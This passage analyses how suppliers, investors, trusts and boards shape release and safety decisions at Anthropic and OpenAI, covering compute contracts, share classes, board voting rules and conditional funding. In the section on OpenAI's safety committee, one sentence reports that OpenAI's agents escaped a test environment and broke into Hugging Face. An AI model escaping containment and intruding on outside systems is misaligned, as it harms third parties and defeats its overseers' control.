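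The $27.5 billion still conditional is about 11% of the cash Anthropic had after the listing, so Anthropic could go without it for some time. The conditions would matter much more to a lab that needed the next payment to cover its bills.

### The computing bill

Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and at least $47.2 billion with Microsoft through June 2033. It must pay these minimums even if it uses less computing power than it expected. The money is not all due at once, because Anthropic pays only as the cloud providers deliver the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

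Anthropic can end its computing contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, though it can also cancel any part of the Microsoft deal for which the capacity never arrived. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that fixed computing bills could squeeze Anthropic's profits if demand slows, because its customers can leave at any time.

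The Google and Amazon minimums together average about $27.5 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, though it was growing quickly.

A fixed computing bill makes a delayed release more expensive. In the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic about 55% of its revenue. If a delay lost it $1 billion of sales and it could cut its computing bill in proportion, it would save about $550 million and lose about $450 million overall. With a fixed bill, it would lose the full $1 billion. The true cost would probably lie in between, because Anthropic could use the spare computing power for research or to serve customers of its older models.

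The contracts create this pressure even if nobody at Amazon or Google asks for faster releases. It would be just as strong if the two companies owned no shares.

Anthropic matters much less to Amazon and Google as a customer. Cape Fear Advisors put Anthropic's yearly commitment to Google at about 4.1% of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Anthropic's commitment to Amazon at 1.5% of Amazon's revenue.

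Amazon's Anthropic shares and remaining notes were worth about $289 billion at the listing price. A 4% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon about $11.6 billion on paper, slightly more than an average year of Anthropic's minimum payments. Amazon therefore has equally strong reasons to want to avoid a scandal that would damage Anthropic and a delay that would let competitors overtake it.

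### What the clouds can see and withhold

Many customers buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts. Amazon, for example, sells it through its Bedrock service, according to Fortune (2026). These cloud marketplaces bill the customers, take a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. They accounted for 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, EconoTimes reports. In the first nine months of 2026, the share was about 44%.

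The arrangement gives Amazon and Google information that most shareholders never get. Anthropic says they have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate". They may also learn things about its operations that help their own competing models, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova. They will still have this access after Anthropic goes public, when investors' contractual information rights end.

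A cloud company can learn little from Claude's prices and sales about whether the next model is safe. That information would be much more useful to Google for pricing Gemini than for objecting to a dangerous release.

The cloud providers could also limit Anthropic's access to computing power and customers. Anthropic warns that they may give priority to their own computing needs or to other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon has also invested in OpenAI. A cloud provider could perhaps refuse to sell a new Claude model until Anthropic had tested it further, or promote its own models instead. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts, so it is unclear whether they allow this.

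Such a refusal would be more likely to slow a release than stop it, because Anthropic could still sell the model directly and through the other two cloud providers. A provider that withheld promised computing power would take a bigger risk, since a serious breach could free Anthropic from the rest of the contract. Amazon could lose most of $110 billion in guaranteed sales that way.

Cloud providers have more freedom with computing capacity they have not yet promised. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more than it has already ordered. A provider could offer that extra capacity later, charge more for it or sell it to a competitor without breaking any agreement.

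Anthropic can reduce its dependence on a single cloud by buying from several. It has also committed to more capacity using Google's TPU chips, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031 at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Google is only one of the suppliers, but it can still be involved when its chips run in another company's data centre. By July 2026, it had agreed to cover up to $44 billion of rent on data centres it does not own. It does this to help sell TPUs, according to Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*.

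### The other suppliers that bought shares

Cape Fear Advisors list what each of the seven buyers paid in the $26 billion private sale:

| Buyer | Amount | Connection with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | Cloud services and chips |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | Chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Chips |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | Leases computing equipment to Anthropic |
| Micron | $1 billion | Makes memory chips for the industry |
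| Microsoft | $1 billion | Cloud services |
| TSMC Partners, an arm of the chipmaker TSMC | $0.5 billion | Manufactures chips for the industry |

All seven bought Class N shares at the public price. Together they got only 2.4% of Anthropic, and Nvidia got 0.9% for $10 billion. Even if the shares had carried votes, stakes this small would have had almost no effect on Anthropic's decisions.

The investments make more sense as support for a large customer. Broadcom, for example, invested $1 billion and expects about $125 billion in rent over five years. An investor in this position gains from Anthropic's growth mainly through its own sales, so it has more reason to want Anthropic to use many chips than to care when a particular model comes out.

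These buyers did not agree to hold their new shares for a set period, so they can sell sooner than investors who did, although securities law still restricts how they sell.

### Do votes matter less than supply?

Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considers it a serious problem that Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. She told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic says the conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

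That warning is weak evidence that anyone has pressed Anthropic on a decision, because a company going public has good legal reasons to list every risk it can think of. Zinner also cautions that the suppliers' contractual rights do not show that any supplier has used them as pressure.

Amazon and Google's lack of votes most clearly limits their influence over formal decisions. They cannot elect or remove a director at Anthropic, so they have no direct way to replace the people who decide on releases. Anthropic also has enough cash to absorb a delay of several months. But it could not quickly use that cash to replace a large block of computing power, which a supplier could withdraw without owning any shares.

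Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that rents it Nvidia chips, are the clearest example of this. SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic and did not take part in the private sale. Anthropic expected to pay it about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, more than its combined minimum payments to Google and Amazon average per month. Either side can cancel the contracts on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

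SpaceXAI could therefore force Anthropic to find a lot of computing power in three months, which might delay a new model or limit how many customers could use it. SpaceX would lose a lot of money by doing so, since the deal's yearly value equals about 63% of SpaceX's revenue.

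## What power did venture investors have on Anthropic's board, and what did the listing change?

Before Anthropic listed its shares, its investors elected one of its seven directors, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. A clause in the March 2025 charter gave this director extra weight on a secret list of decisions. Anthropic dropped the clause in September 2026, and the listing two months later ended the investors' right to elect a director. Seven founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake, now choose the whole board.

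### The seven seats

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, set out who held each seat in early October:

| Who elected the directors | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Common shareholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president |
| Preferred shareholders with votes | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings of Netflix, the former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis, and one empty seat |

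The Trust's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic (2026) says they hold no equity in the company and are independent of its managers and investors, and describes the Trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI.

The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that the Trust's appointees first became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Narasimhan joined. The majority lasted about a month, until Jay Kreps, another Trust appointee, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in late October.

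The vacancy left the board with three Trust directors and three others, the two Amodeis and Razavi. Under the charter, the chief executive gets a second vote to break a tie, unless he has a conflict of interest. Razavi's vote therefore decided the outcome if the Amodeis disagreed with the Trust directors. The Trust directors won by four votes to two if she joined them, but if she sided with the Amodeis, Dario Amodei could break the three-three tie. The Trust could have ended her deciding vote at any time by filling its vacant seat.

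### The 61% clause

The March 2025 charter gave Razavi a further advantage that was not in the 2023 version. On matters listed in Anthropic's investors' rights agreement, which was not public, the board could need the vote of either the investor-elected director or "at least 61% of the then serving directors".

A bare majority of Trust directors falls just short of 61% on a board of five or seven:

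| Directors serving | Chosen by the Trust | Their share of votes | Votes needed to reach 61% | Could they act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 4 | No |
| 7 | 4 | 57% | 5 | No |
| 6, with a Trust seat empty | 3 | 50% | 4 | No |
| 6, with another seat empty | 4 | 67% | 4 | Yes |

On a full board of seven, the Trust's four directors needed a fifth vote, from Razavi or one of the Amodeis, to pass a proposal. Five votes would have given them 71%. Razavi could therefore block a proposal that all four supported only if both Amodeis also voted against it.

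How much the clause mattered depended on the list, which Anthropic kept secret. The National Venture Capital Association's model agreement includes hiring and dismissing executive officers on its equivalent list. If Anthropic's did the same, the Trust's directors could not have removed Dario Amodei without help from Amodei himself, his sister or Razavi. Razavi would have been the most likely of the three to agree, so a partner in a venture fund could have had the deciding vote on who ran the company.

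The clause could stop the Trust's directors from acting, but it gave investors no way to force a release or a delay. A block on dismissing the chief executive would have protected a cautious chief executive as well as a hasty one.

The September 2026 charter left the investor-elected director with one stated power, which was financial. Without her approval, certain new share issues, such as those for an employee option plan, triggered terms that protected existing holders against dilution. loops thought the investors' rights agreement probably gave her other powers, but the agreement was still private.

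### Could investors have removed the Trust?

Investors' other possible route to control was to override the Trust. Readers of the charter in late 2025 found two ways to reach the necessary vote. One required 85% of all voting stock. The other required all of the following:

- 75% of the founders' shares;
- 50% of the Series A preferred shares, which Anthropic sold in its first large funding round;
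- 75% of the other preferred shares with votes.

Venture funds could not use either route alone. The second needed the support of most of the founders, and if the seven held equal amounts, any two of them could block it. The first probably needed the founders too, because it required an 85% vote, which they could block together with a little over 15%. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) puts each founder's holding at about 240 million voting shares in October 2026, or roughly 1.7 billion in all. That is nearly 18% of the shares that Amazon and Google do not own, even using the larger share count after the listing.

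The 2023 charter also required 75% of the board to approve changes to its terms on the Trust, which means four directors out of five or six out of seven. Once the Trust had elected a majority of the board, the directors it had elected could block such changes.

Outsiders still disagreed about whether the Trust had real power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless*, written before the charter was public, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything they disliked. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described an academic paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but found that it had a "kill switch", because a supermajority of investors could end the Trust.

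loops read the September 2026 charter differently. It let Anthropic turn the Trust's special share into ordinary stock only if the Trust itself agreed, in addition to large majorities of several classes of shareholder. Any way of abolishing the Trust against its will would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. loops presumed that the agreement contained one.

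The charter alone cannot settle this dispute, but it suggests that the founders mattered more than the venture funds, since a vote to override the Trust would almost certainly have needed the founders' support. In late October, during the listing campaign, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the Trust could block important decisions under rules that were still undisclosed.

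At least some of that blocking power seems to work through advance notice. Anthropic must warn the Trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of its shares changes hands. loops presumes that this notice is meant to let the Trust's directors step in. "Transfer" probably means handing over the model itself, so ordinary sales of access to Claude may not count.

A second criticism concerns the trustees' expertise. The four in office at the time of the listing campaign were:

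- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Trustees with this background may be well placed to resist investor pressure, but they would depend on others to tell them whether a particular model was dangerous.

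### What the listing changed

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, other ordinary investors and the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F, a single share | Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
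| T, a single share | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. There are three such directors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting. The Trust elects the other four.

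The founders together hold 50.1% of the general vote, so they can win even if every other shareholder opposes them. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that their votes will usually not change the result. New share sales cannot dilute the founders' voting share, and it does not depend on their wealth. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and keep a say over the controlling vote.

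According to figures Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's arrangement is more unusual because a separate body elects most of the board, so the founders' majority among shareholders does not give them a majority of directors.

Founder LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder, is not among them.

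Outside investors can decide a general vote if the founders are divided. When no majority of the founders in the company agrees, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If 60% of Class A votes favour the proposal, 60% of Class F votes also count in favour, and it passes. The founders' own Class A shares count towards that result, but funds and the public hold most of the rest.

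### The investors' seat and their private agreement

The investors lost their separate right to elect a director when Anthropic listed. Popular AI points out that the Trust and Founder LLC can together elect every member of the board. Razavi was still a director in late October. A venture partner can still sit on the board, but only if the founders or the Trust want one there. Such a director would have less reason to worry about displeasing the funds, because the funds could not elect or remove them.

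It is less clear whether any of the investors' rights agreement survived the listing. Any rights to private information probably ended then, as they do under the industry's model contract. Other terms could have survived, such as a right to have the company register an investor's shares for sale. But any power the agreement gave the investor-elected director would be of little use now that investors no longer elect one.

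Venture funds have therefore lost their reserved place on Anthropic's board but gained shares they can eventually sell on the stock market. This should weaken their pressure on the board, though the founders and many employees also own shares and would lose money if a long delay hurt the price.

### How founders and employees could overrule the Trust

The founders have a way to contest one of the four seats that make up the Trust's board majority. According to 凤凰网, this seat belongs to a "designated" director. When the Trust nominates someone for it, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

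The Trust and the founders thus each have three seats that nobody else can contest in this way. If they disagree, employees can decide who holds the seventh seat. Mowshowitz similarly concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require the committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because of the Trust's power over the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The Trust's control therefore allows Amodei, a founder, to help judge the Trust's choice of director.

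In the employee vote, staff who joined Anthropic for its stated mission might defend a cautious director, while staff with valuable shares might prefer one who favours growth. They also work for the founders, who know them much better than the trustees do. OpenAI's experience suggests that employees could have influence even without a formal vote. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Sam Altman returned four days after his dismissal, following an employee revolt and pressure from investors.

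Even an uncontested Trust would influence a release only indirectly. According to the prospectus, it has no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees choose and advise directors, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives decide how to train and deploy Claude. Two of the Trust's directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee in October. A trustee worried about a new model would probably have to persuade directors like these to act, or replace them, which could take longer than the release.

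The founders' special share disappears if Founder LLC has fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then control the general vote and the seats that the founders now fill. They could not replace those directors all at once, because the board would switch to staggered three-year terms, with about a third of directors up for election each year. The Trust would still elect the majority of the board, because its share has no expiry date.

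## What hold do Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have over OpenAI?

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have influence over OpenAI mainly because it needs their data centres and chips. Amazon can also withhold $35 billion until OpenAI lists its shares or reaches a technological milestone. None of the three can choose a director of OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the for-profit company, appoints the whole board, although after the October 2025 restructuring it owned only about 26% of the company and Microsoft owned about 27%.

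### The Foundation's control

Employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47% in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's Class N stock lets it replace directors at any time. Anthropic also has shares called Class N, but those carry no ordinary votes.

The Foundation must also approve some of the company's largest decisions. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), these include selling the company, changing its stated mission and, with some exceptions, creating new shares that carry a vote on directors.

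When making safety decisions, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt a model's release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no comparable power, since it can only choose and advise directors.

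The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised the restructuring, found this encouraging but noted that the reasons and dates are not public.

The campaign doubts that the committee is independent enough or has enough staff. At the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second director who would serve only the Foundation, and had not done so by September. The campaign found no sign of staff dedicated to helping the committee, whose members all work part-time. It also could not tell what the committee knew before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face,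 a platform for sharing AI models.

The Foundation has a financial interest in OpenAI's growth too. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), board chair Taylor wrote that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation will have for its charitable work. The Foundation also holds a warrant entitling it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the Foundation's rights to further shares, presumably this warrant, at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that the warrant could bias the safety committee towards speed.

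Other shareholders have one way to challenge the Foundation's choices. According to the same statement, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove a director, though the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, the remaining investors would need Microsoft's help, because they held 47% in October 2025, while the Foundation and Microsoft together held 53%. The Foundation would also appoint the replacement, so investors who removed a cautious director could not choose a less cautious successor.

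### How far the 2026 rounds diluted the stakes

The table shows estimates of how far the $122 billion round of March 2026 diluted the older stakes, assuming that the Foundation and Microsoft bought nothing and that OpenAI issued no other shares.

| Holder | October 2025 | Estimate with Amazon's first $15 billion only | Estimate with Amazon's full $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 23% | 22% |
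| Microsoft | 27% | 24% | 23% |
| Amazon | None reported | 2% | 6% |
| Nvidia | Under 1% | 4% | 4% |

The $15 billion that OpenAI raised in November 2026 would lower each figure by less than half a percentage point. Even at the lower estimates, shareholders would need Microsoft's support to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, because the other holders would have only about 55% of the votes.

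OpenAI's own figures roughly support the estimate for the Foundation. In February, OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at more than $180 billion, which is at least 21% of the company's value including the $110 billion of investment announced the same day.

Microsoft's accounts seem to contradict this estimate, as they still put its stake in OpenAI at about 27% at the end of March 2026, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). Its annual report for the year to June gave the same figure and valued the stake at $135 billion, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*.

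The 27% figure for Microsoft's stake probably dates from the restructuring, since $135 billion is 27% of OpenAI's $500 billion valuation at that time. To keep 27% through the March round, Microsoft would have had to buy about $33 billion of new shares, but only $12 billion was left after Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank bought theirs.

### What Microsoft is still entitled to

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement in April 2026. The new terms, which OpenAI (2026) summarised, loosened several of Microsoft's older rights:

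| Subject | Before April 2026 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and other intellectual property | Exclusive licence | Non-exclusive licence until 2032 |
| Payments from OpenAI to Microsoft | A share of revenue, with a link to AGI | The same share until 2030, up to a total cap, whatever OpenAI's technical progress |
| Payments from Microsoft to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |
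| Cloud services | Some products only on Microsoft's Azure | Azure first, then any cloud |

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The two companies did not announce the cap on these payments. Particle News' *OpenAI-Microsoft deal caps revenue share at $38 billion* puts it at $38 billion, but Particle News is a news aggregator, so this figure is less certain than the other terms.

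The revenue share gives Microsoft a direct interest in release dates. If a delay cost OpenAI $1 billion of sales, Microsoft would receive $200 million less that year. But once OpenAI's payments reach the cap, extra sales no longer increase what Microsoft receives from the revenue share. At its autumn 2026 revenue of about $50 billion a year, OpenAI would pay Microsoft $10 billion a year. If the reported $38 billion cap covers only payments made since April, OpenAI would reach it in just under four years, or sooner if revenue grows. A short delay would then mostly postpone Microsoft's payments, with little effect on their total.

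Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including Azure services and the revenue share, according to CentrumXP. That is about twice the $11.9 billion Microsoft had paid by then towards its $13 billion investment commitment. OpenAI has committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

The "Azure first" rule requires OpenAI to launch products on Azure before other clouds, unless Microsoft cannot support the product and chooses not to. Microsoft could perhaps delay a launch by preparing slowly, but the published summary gives it no right to forbid one.

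The Foundation's safety committee has power over the actions of OpenAI's for-profit company. If the committee halts a model, it is unclear from OpenAI's summary whether Microsoft could still obtain that model under its licence and offer it in its own products.

### The end of the AGI clause

AGI usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people, though there is no agreed test for it. Microsoft's original licence excluded AGI. A declaration that OpenAI had built AGI could therefore have ended Microsoft's access to the most valuable models, and OpenAI's board would have been free to keep such a system off the market.

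The October 2025 agreement removed much of this threat. Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any models that an independent panel verifies as AGI, according to *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025). Not For Private Gain regretted the change, because OpenAI had once promised that its nonprofit would govern AGI.

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it had not changed. Under terms announced two months later, the payments became "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a software developer who compared the two announcements, concluded that the AGI clause was apparently no longer in effect. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, read the new terms the same way.

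The old clause gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and gave Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. The licence and the payments now have fixed dates, so neither company gains much under this contract from whether AGI is declared. Amazon's contract may have brought back a similar incentive.

### How much influence did Britain's regulator find?

The most detailed evidence on how Microsoft used its position is in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority. It distinguishes "material influence", the ability to affect a company's policy, from "de facto control", the ability to determine it. The regulator found that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it.

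Microsoft had few formal rights. It had the kinds of vetoes that financial investors typically get, but no right to appoint a director. After the November 2023 board crisis, it gained the right to send an observer to the nonprofit's board, and it gave up that right in July 2024. OpenAI also had to disclose certain information to Microsoft, but the description of that information is redacted in the published decision.

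Microsoft's informal influence went further. Senior managers at Microsoft and OpenAI were in regular contact, and the regulator saw cases where Microsoft used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert considerable influence. Microsoft was also OpenAI's only supplier of computing power for several years, which gave it "a means to exert significant pressure".

In early 2023, for example, OpenAI asked Microsoft about a plan to work with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company built its own product with OpenAI's publicly sold service instead. The reasons are blacked out, so the case suggests but does not prove that Microsoft objected.

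During the inquiry, OpenAI first told the regulator that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it, but later gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. By then the companies were renegotiating their relationship, so OpenAI had a reason to stress its dependence. The regulator also read internal documents from both companies, so it did not have to rely on either of OpenAI's accounts.

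These findings concern commercial policy. OpenAI said it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide resources between research, safety work and products. The published text contains no case of Microsoft pressing OpenAI to shorten a safety test or hold back a dangerous model.

Microsoft's influence has probably declined since March 2025. Even then, the regulator pointed to OpenAI's new investors and its freedom to get some computing power elsewhere. The 2026 agreement then ended Microsoft's exclusive licence and let OpenAI sell through other clouds. But Microsoft still accounts for its stake using the equity method, which companies normally use when they have significant influence over another business.

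### Amazon's $35 billion condition

Amazon's investment in OpenAI in February 2026 came with a large order. According to Directions on Microsoft, OpenAI planned to use 2 gigawatts of computing capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. That is roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, and its April agreement with OpenAI then let OpenAI sell through any cloud.

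The Republic reported in February that Amazon would pay the remaining $35 billion "in the coming months", but by November OpenAI was planning to go public in 2027, according to Deutscher. Until it does, only the technological milestone can trigger the payment.

The listing condition rewards OpenAI for whatever makes its shares easier to sell, such as fast revenue growth and popular new products. It also gives OpenAI a strong reason to avoid a public disaster shortly before the sale, but less reason to avoid risks that investors cannot see, such as a weakness in a model used only internally.

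A listing could also reopen the question of who controls OpenAI. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's rights will survive a listing. The Foundation would have to approve any change that specifically harmed its Class N rights, and must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a material cut in them. New investors could still ask for such a change as a condition of buying shares, and $35 billion from Amazon would give OpenAI more reason to complete the sale.

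The incentive the milestone creates depends on its definition, which OpenAI's announcement of the deal does not include. Bloomberg describes it only as technological. Siegler, citing a report by The Information, thinks it might be AGI. The announcement also gives no deadline and does not name who would judge whether OpenAI had reached the milestone.

If OpenAI could meet the milestone with an internal system, it would have a reason to use more computing power to make its models more capable, but it would not need to release them. If the milestone were based on a product or its sales, OpenAI would have a reason to release. In either case, it would have a reason to train its models for the agreed test and to interpret a doubtful result as a success.

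If the milestone is AGI, it is especially important who decides whether OpenAI has reached it. Not For Private Gain cites a recent interview in which Sam Altman said he expected that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. If his opinion were enough to trigger the payment, it could fall due very soon. Amazon probably asked for a stricter test, as Microsoft did when it agreed to an independent panel.

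Amazon may not want to withhold the money. Siegler's estimate of its stake assumes that Amazon would pay the same share price for the later $35 billion as for the first $15 billion. At the $852 billion valuation, $35 billion would buy about 4.1% of OpenAI, which would be worth about $51 billion at November's valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the price is fixed, Amazon would be eager for OpenAI to meet a condition while the valuation stayed high, but would have more reason to insist on a strict reading of the milestone if the valuation fell below $852 billion.

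OpenAI would suffer more from losing $35 billion than Anthropic would from losing its own conditional funding. That $35 billion is more than twice what OpenAI had raised in its November round by the middle of that month.

### Nvidia's investment and the money that comes back

Nvidia's $30 billion investment in the same round replaced a plan to put in up to $100 billion over time. Siegler estimates that the larger plan might eventually have given Nvidia as much as 15% of OpenAI.

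OpenAI announced at the same time that it would use 3 gigawatts of Nvidia-based capacity to run models and 2 gigawatts to train them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round* describes the cash and these commitments as parts of one announcement. OpenAI may pay Nvidia directly, or pay a cloud company that buys Nvidia's chips. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, already run Nvidia systems for OpenAI.

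Critics call this circular financing, because the investor's money returns as payment for its products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $30 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on chips that cost the chipmaker $9 billion to make. The chipmaker gets its $30 billion back and still owns the shares. In effect, it has paid $9 billion for shares that would cost another investor $30 billion.

The chipmaker gets the full benefit of this bargain only if the lab could not have bought the chips without the investment. If the lab would have bought them anyway, the chipmaker has paid the full $30 billion for its shares. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since OpenAI had other investors but also needed more chips than it could easily afford.

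Circular financing can make demand for chips look stronger than it is, because some of the customer's money came from the seller. Like Anthropic's suppliers, Nvidia gains when its customer uses more chips. It would therefore have little objection to longer safety tests, which also use chips, but would object much more to a plan to train fewer or smaller models.

Amazon's investment works in a similar way through its orders for Trainium capacity. So does Microsoft's, through Azure.

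### A small stake and a large bill

By July 2026, OpenAI had committed to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centres, according to a report by The Information that Deutscher cites. That is more than five times the size of the March round and about 13 years of revenue at OpenAI's autumn rate. Spread evenly over eight years, it would come to about $83 billion a year, well above OpenAI's current annual revenue of about $50 billion.

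Commitments this large make sustained growth more important to OpenAI than any one release. Losing 5% of a quarter's revenue to a delayed release would cost it about $625 million, less than 0.1% of the total commitments. OpenAI could afford several such delays, but releasing new models half as often could stop revenue from growing enough to cover the payments.

The suppliers' leverage also has little to do with the size of their stakes, because it comes from providing computing capacity that OpenAI needs. If Nvidia delivered one of the five planned gigawatts six months late, OpenAI might have to postpone a training run or limit how many people could use a new model.

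OpenAI has tried to reduce this dependence by using several clouds. This reduces its dependence on Microsoft more than on Nvidia, whose chips also run in the data centres of OpenAI's other suppliers. Amazon's Trainium and the chip OpenAI has developed with Broadcom to run its models are real alternatives, but OpenAI plans to use much more Nvidia capacity than Trainium.

Suppliers would also lose money by putting pressure on OpenAI. Microsoft expects $250 billion of further Azure purchases, and a public dispute could lower the value of its shares in OpenAI. Withholding computing capacity is a crude way to influence a safety decision, because it would slow safety research and existing products as well as the model in question. A supplier is more likely to use this power to get better commercial terms.

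## How did SoftBank's conditional financing press OpenAI to restructure?

In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. The deal gave OpenAI until about the end of the year to change how it divided its profits, and the total could fall by half if it missed that deadline. OpenAI finished the change in October, and its investors got shares with no limit on their returns. The nonprofit kept control of the board and the safety committee after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened.

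### The profit cap and the first deadline

OpenAI originally capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. The cap was 100 times for the first investors, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. OpenAI said it had introduced the cap to balance commercial aims with safety, "rather than focusing on pure profit-maximization", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say* (2024).

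A cap on returns can make haste less attractive to investors. In the earlier example of a venture fund with $25 million in a lab, the hasty plan gave the stake a one-in-five chance of reaching $1 billion, and the fund's managers could expect $27 million on average. If the lab capped returns at 20 times the investment, the stake could reach only $500 million and the managers' average would drop to $7 million. They would still prefer the hasty plan, but they would gain much less from it. A cap of 100 times the investment would make no difference here.

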